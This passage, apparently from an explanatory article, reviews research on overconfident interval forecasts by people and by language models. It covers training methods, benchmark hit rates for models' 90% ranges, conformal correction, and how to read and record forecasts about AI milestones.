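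Haran and colleagues hoped that the method would also make people consider more possibilities. Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubted that wider ranges were good evidence of this, because people who see many empty bins may feel pressure to put something in ones they consider impossible. They ran ten preregistered studies in which participants predicted the results of sports games or other people's preferences. Some participants filled in a distribution, while others gave a 90% range or did neither. Everyone then answered the same questions about their confidence in their best guess, such as how likely it was to be within five points of the result.

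Filling in the bins usually made people more confident. In the two basketball studies, it raised the probability people assigned to their own predictions by about five percentage points. In the third study, it raised confidence whether people made their prediction before or after filling in the bins. Some of the ten studies, including the first and the fourth, found no significant effect, and none found a reliable decrease. Participants were overconfident in every condition, so the added confidence made their overconfidence worse.

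In most of the studies that allowed the comparison, the ranges Hu and Simmons calculated from the bins were still wider than the ranges people gave directly. The exercise therefore widened people's ranges and also made them surer of their best guess. This happened partly because people put most of their probability close to their prediction, which seems to have reassured them, and spread a little over the other bins. Some participants first ticked the outcomes they thought possible, and more than 60% of them then gave probability to outcomes they had not ticked.

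These results don't refute the higher hit rates, because Hu and Simmons measured confidence in a best guess, not how often 90% ranges contained the right answer. Someone who needs a wide range and has the time and software can still get one from SPIES. But a planner shouldn't expect SPIES to make the forecaster more cautious, and should take the range from the bins without asking afterwards how sure the forecaster feels.

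Filling in a distribution seems to work best when people already have the information in front of them. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild controlled the numbers participants saw, so every question had a known correct answer. Participants who drew the whole distribution on a screen were more accurate than those who answered standard questions about it. The participants didn't have to come up with cases of their own, which is the step where errors begin according to the sampling account.

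### What training has achieved

Feedback on produced ranges works slowly. In Jørgensen's experiment, the professionals who produced 90% ranges were given the correct answer after each task, and they took 40 tasks to raise their hit rate from 58% to 81%. Some of that rise probably came from better estimates or easier tasks, since the hit rate of the fixed ranges also rose six points over the last 30 tasks. In an experiment by Connolly and Dean, programmers' 98% ranges contained the actual effort for only 60% of tasks, and training in how to set a minimum and a maximum raised this to about 70%.

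People seem to learn faster when they get feedback on probabilities. When Jørgensen's professionals moved from the training projects to the main tasks, the hit rate of the fixed ranges fell from 83% to 67%. Their average confidence fell from 83% to 73% within the first ten tasks and was within two points of the hit rate after that.

Earlier attempts to reduce overconfidence through feedback had mostly failed, and Bolger and Önkal-Atay set out to show that feedback could work under favourable conditions. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), they report that forecasters were overconfident at first and improved significantly after feedback. The forecasters mostly learned how noisy the series of numbers was, and did not resort to enormous ranges. What they learned may not help someone who estimates a different kind of quantity every time.

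Practice in judging ranges does little to improve the ranges people produce. In Hansson and colleagues' experiment, people who had evaluated 120 ranges without feedback were as overconfident when they produced their own as people who had never judged any. People who had used ADINA also went back to narrow ranges when they next gave one directly. The evidence that practice with SPIES carries over is mixed. People who had used it for eight presidents later gave 90% ranges that averaged 21 years wide, compared with 16 for people who had not, but Hu and Simmons could not replicate this effect in what they consider a cleaner test. The safest course is to practise in the format the job requires, although that advice is inferred from these failures and not from a training trial.

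A practice sheet should also record felt confidence beside hits, because two trainees with the same low score may need different practice. A trainee who felt only 50% sure of her 90% ranges can improve at once by widening each range until she feels 90% sure of it. A trainee who already felt 90% sure needs many more questions with answers, until she learns how often she is right when she feels that sure. This advice is also an inference, based on evidence that people differ widely in how much they believe their own ranges.

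Calibration courses often use an imaginary bet to measure how confident a trainee feels. She chooses between winning a prize if the answer lies in her 90% range and drawing a ticket from a bag in which nine out of ten tickets win the same prize. If she prefers the bag, she is less than 90% sure of her range. The training sheet should also include the width of each range, so that absurdly wide ranges don't count as good ones.

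## How to read interval forecasts made by AI models and about AI

People now ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for ranges they would once have asked a colleague to estimate. A 90% range from a model needs the same check as one from a person, which is to see how often similar ranges have contained the true value.

### How often models' 90% ranges are right

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) reported testing 11 models on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles. The answers were numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the shortfall in the world's silver supply. Each model could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90% range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the correct answer most often, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. At the lower end, DeepSeek v3.2 reached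 61.5%.

With 1,000 independent questions, a calibrated model would almost always score between 88% and 92%, so bad luck can't explain these results. If the errors followed a normal distribution, Gemini's ranges would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times. Some of the questions may also have been too easy. One of the three sample questions in the paper is how much climate finance developed nations have agreed to provide each year by 2035, and governments had settled on $300 billion in November 2024. Questions like that raise the hit rate of any model that can look up the answer.

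Hit rates varied widely around the average, depending on the question. Most models had hit rates above 80% when the answer lay between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. Across all models, the hit rate was about 86% when the model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think that models search more when a question is hard, so a long search history is a reason to trust the range less.

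The researchers also asked three slightly older models for ranges at different confidence levels. All three gave wider ranges at 95% than at 80%, but they did not widen them enough, and the shortfall grew with the confidence level. The models still adjusted better than the programming students, who also saw only one level each and whose ranges were no wider at higher levels.

When the prompt omitted the percentage and the models gave free-choice intervals, GPT-5.4's hit rate fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. Assuming normally distributed errors, adding "90%" raised GPT-5.4's hit rate as much as widening its ranges by 16% would have, but reaching 90% would have required widening them by 65%. For questions like these, an unlabelled range from either model contains the true answer roughly two times in three, and a range labelled 90% contains it roughly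 three times in four.

### Scoring width and misses together

A model could reach any hit rate by giving enormous ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also use the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. Lower scores are better. A 90% range gets 1 point per unit of width, plus 20 points per unit of any miss. This is the scoring rule described earlier, under which an honest range does best. The penalty per unit of a miss is 2 divided by the permitted miss rate, so it rises to 200 points for a 99% range.

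Suppose the lecture organiser predicts an audience of 80 to 200 and 230 people come. She scores 120 for the width and 20 × 30 = 600 for the miss, for a total of 720. A range of 42 to 276 would have scored only 234. If 150 people had come, the narrow range would have scored 120 and the wide one 234.

Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms before scoring so that questions about billions don't outweigh questions about percentages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a hit rate of 68.0% and a poor score, and they conclude that its ranges were wide and still missed. The score alone can't show that, because narrow ranges that miss by a long way would also score poorly. It therefore helps to compare models on hit rate and typical width as well as score.

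### When the percentage makes no difference

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small, inexpensive models that are now well out of date. Its October 2025 benchmark, FermiEval, uses estimation puzzles from Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10^13 for the pennies), and the model gives two whole-number exponents as its bounds.

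GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the correct answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. Epstein and colleagues then tried getting ranges from the same model without asking for bounds. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer with a single exponent, looked up the probabilities of the candidate numbers, and collected the most likely ones until their combined probability passed the requested level.

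| Requested confidence | Hit rate of written ranges | Hit rate of sets from token probabilities | 65% of the requested figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 59% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 64% |

The sets came much closer to the requested hit rate. At 90%, they fell 5 points short, while the written ranges fell 27 points short. Much of the written ranges' shortfall therefore seems to arise when the model turns its probabilities into bounds, just as the traveller's 90% range was narrower than her own beliefs justified. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the prompt for written ranges allowed brief reasoning and the prompt for single numbers did not. At 90%, the sets also had a worse interval score than the written ranges (33.3 against 27.9), so some of their extra hits came from excessive width.

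Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it used only a random slice of its full distribution each time it answers. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a range that covers 90% of the slice has a hit rate of 0.65 × 90%, or about 59%. The table's last column gives this prediction for each level. The prediction fits fairly well, but so does the simpler idea that the hit rate was about 62% whatever percentage was requested.

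The slice account suggests a remedy. If each answer misses a different part of the distribution, someone could ask the same question many times and take the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that this would recover the right 90% range if their account is correct, but they don't report testing the method.

### Correcting a model's ranges from its record

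A user with a record of a model's past ranges can use a method called conformal correction to adjust new ones, without knowing why the old ones were too narrow. Suppose the organiser has 19 of a model's 90% ranges for past lectures, together with the actual audiences. For each lecture, she records how many people the audience fell outside the range by or, if it fell inside, its distance from the nearer bound as a negative number. She sorts the 19 numbers from smallest to largest and takes the 18th, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that number is 35, she adds 35 to the upper bound of the next range and subtracts 35 from the lower bound.

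The corrected range has at least a 90% chance of containing the audience if the next lecture is like the earlier ones. The method doesn't assume a normal distribution, unlike the widening factor of 1.95 used earlier for a 60% range. But higher levels need more data, and a 99% correction needs at least 99 past ranges. The method also adds the same margin to every range, so ranges for easy questions become too wide and ranges for hard ones stay too narrow, as a range for a stadium concert would with a margin of 35 people.

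Epstein and colleagues calculated their corrections from 500 questions and tested them on another 500. The corrected ranges had hit rates close to the requested levels. Averaged over three models, the interval score fell by a quarter at 90% and by 59% at 99%, where the original hit rates had been furthest from the requested level.

### Has anyone asked a model how sure it is of its own range?

Neither benchmark included the follow-up question from 2005. A researcher could ask a model for a 90% range and then ask, in a new conversation, how likely the true value is to fall inside it. Nobody appears to have published that test, so researchers can't yet separate how much of the shortfalls in QuantSightBench comes from misreading the request and how much from real overconfidence, as the earlier formula does for people.

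The closest match is LifeEval, a test that Michael, BenShushan and colleagues published in May 2026 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and minimum age. Each model guessed the person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. This is interval evaluation, with the range built around the model's own estimate. The correct probabilities come from US life tables.

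For the 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident about narrow ranges and underconfident about wide ones because their confidence rose by only 46 points between the two margins, while the true probability rose by 82. QuantSightBench fixed the percentage instead of the width, and models changed the width too little.

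The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were almost exactly right on average, with 53.5% confidence against a true 54.2%. The other six averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. The questions and most of the models differed from those in QuantSightBench, and the models may have seen the life tables in training, so these results don't establish that models, like people, judge ranges better than they produce them.

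A follow-up question about a model's confidence might not get one stable answer either. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares three ways of asking for confidence in an answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. Another format gave 1 point for a correct answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The model still passed in 26.8% of the cases with a stated confidence of 90 or more. The two measures were practically uncorrelated.

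People seem much readier than models to admit that they are guessing. In the online experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people chose "50:50" for nearly 35% of their answers, more than any other level of confidence. A model may therefore be less likely to express the low confidence that Teigen and Jørgensen found, even if its ranges are no better than people's.

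### What newer results add

QuantSightBench includes no models released since April 2026, and the later results on forecasting skill mostly measure something else. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots compete with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, a team of ten bots beat a team of ten professionals by 3.47 points per question on the 21 questions with continuous numeric answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had lost on numeric questions by 23.2 points. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 0.26 points across all question types that summer, a statistical tie.

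That is a large improvement in a year, and models' ranges may well have improved too. But a score relative to professionals doesn't measure how often a 90% range contains the true value. Bots whose ranges are too narrow could still match the professionals' score if the professionals' ranges are also too narrow, or if the bots' best guesses are more accurate.

Some researchers now ask models for more than two bounds. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), from October, collects seven quantiles for each question, which give 50%, 80% and 90% ranges, and combines the ranges' interval scores into one number. Asking for several levels together lets a model compare each range with the others, as it did for the people who answered at three levels, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked earlier models for a full probability distribution for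 each of 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes. They found that a model's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy.

### Surveys that ask when AI will do something

Predictions about AI often concern a date, and researchers ask for it in two ways. The research group AI Impacts used both in its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It gave some respondents a probability and asked for a time, for example how many years until there was a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task. It gave others a number of years, such as 10 or 20, and asked for a probability. The second group tended to give later forecasts.

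The first format partly resembles interval production, and the second partly resembles interval evaluation. The match is incomplete because each answer gives a single quantile, which is a date paired with the probability that the event happens before it. The dates for 10% and 90% enclose an 80% range, but the respondent never has to judge it as a range. The years that the researchers chose to mention could have anchored the answers and caused the difference between the formats, just as a manager's "1,700 hours" can anchor an estimate.

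We also don't know which format gives better answers, because the main event being forecast hasn't happened. Researchers could at least check whether each respondent is consistent. Someone who gives 2040 as the 50% date should answer 50% when later asked how likely the event is by 2040. If she answers 35%, her second answer implies that her date was too early.

More recent panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, mostly fix the date and ask for a probability or a quantity. One advantage is that a forecast for the end of next year can be scored soon, whereas the 2023 AI Impacts survey's combined forecast of "50% by 2047" can't be scored for decades. That date was 13 years earlier than the 2060 given by the 2022 survey.

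Short-term forecasts about AI can already be scored, and many were wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, greatly underestimated the pace of progress, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These misses are weak evidence of overprecision, because one mistaken belief about the pace of progress can cause them all. They also suggest that some forecasters needed earlier lower bounds more than wider ranges in general.

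### "90%: 2029 to 2045"

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives a 90% range of 2029 to 2045 for an AI milestone. When a colleague asks how sure she is that the range is right, she says 60%. Widening the range by a factor of 1.95 around its midpoint, 2037, gives about 2021 to 2053, which can't be right because it begins in the past.

A log scale avoids this problem. Her bounds are 3 and 19 years after 2026, and widening them by ratios gives about 1.2 and 46 years, or 2027 to 2072. But the result depends on the starting year. Counting from 2027, only a few weeks away, gives about 2028 to 2078.

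Neither calculation accounts for where she thinks the other 40% lies, which is the most important information. She might see a 10% chance that the milestone comes before 2029 and a 30% chance that it comes after 2045 or never. Then her lower bound needs to move only a little and her upper bound a long way. If she instead sees a 30% chance before 2029 and a 10% chance after 2045 or never, the lower bound needs to move most, but it can't move far. She would be 60% sure of the range in both cases, so the formula would widen it identically.

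So the colleague should ask separately how likely the milestone is to happen before 2029, to happen after 2045, and never to happen. The last question matters because the milestone, unlike a population, may have no true value to estimate. If she gives "never" an 8% chance, every upper bound leaves at least 8% beyond it, so she can't give a 90% range with 5% in each tail. It would be better to publish the probabilities themselves.

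### What to record with a published range

A useful record of her forecast might read: "Asked on 5 December 2026 for a 90% range, she gave 2029 to 2045. She puts 10% on the milestone coming before 2029, 60% on it coming from 2029 to 2045, 22% on it coming later and 8% on it never coming." The record should also define the milestone precisely enough that a stranger could tell whether it has happened, and state whether "2045" means the beginning or the end of the year.

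The record of a model's forecast should include the model's exact version, the date, the full prompt and whether the model could search for information. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which mainly tests small open models, recommends choosing one method of measuring confidence and reporting it before comparing calibration, and checking confidence under the prompt that people will use. If the user ran the question several times, the record should include every range, because choosing one afterwards makes the hit rate meaningless.

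A reader who finds only "90%" beside a range should look for the forecaster's or model's hit rate on similar questions and the date of that figure. If no hit rate is given, the 90% is only the confidence level someone requested.
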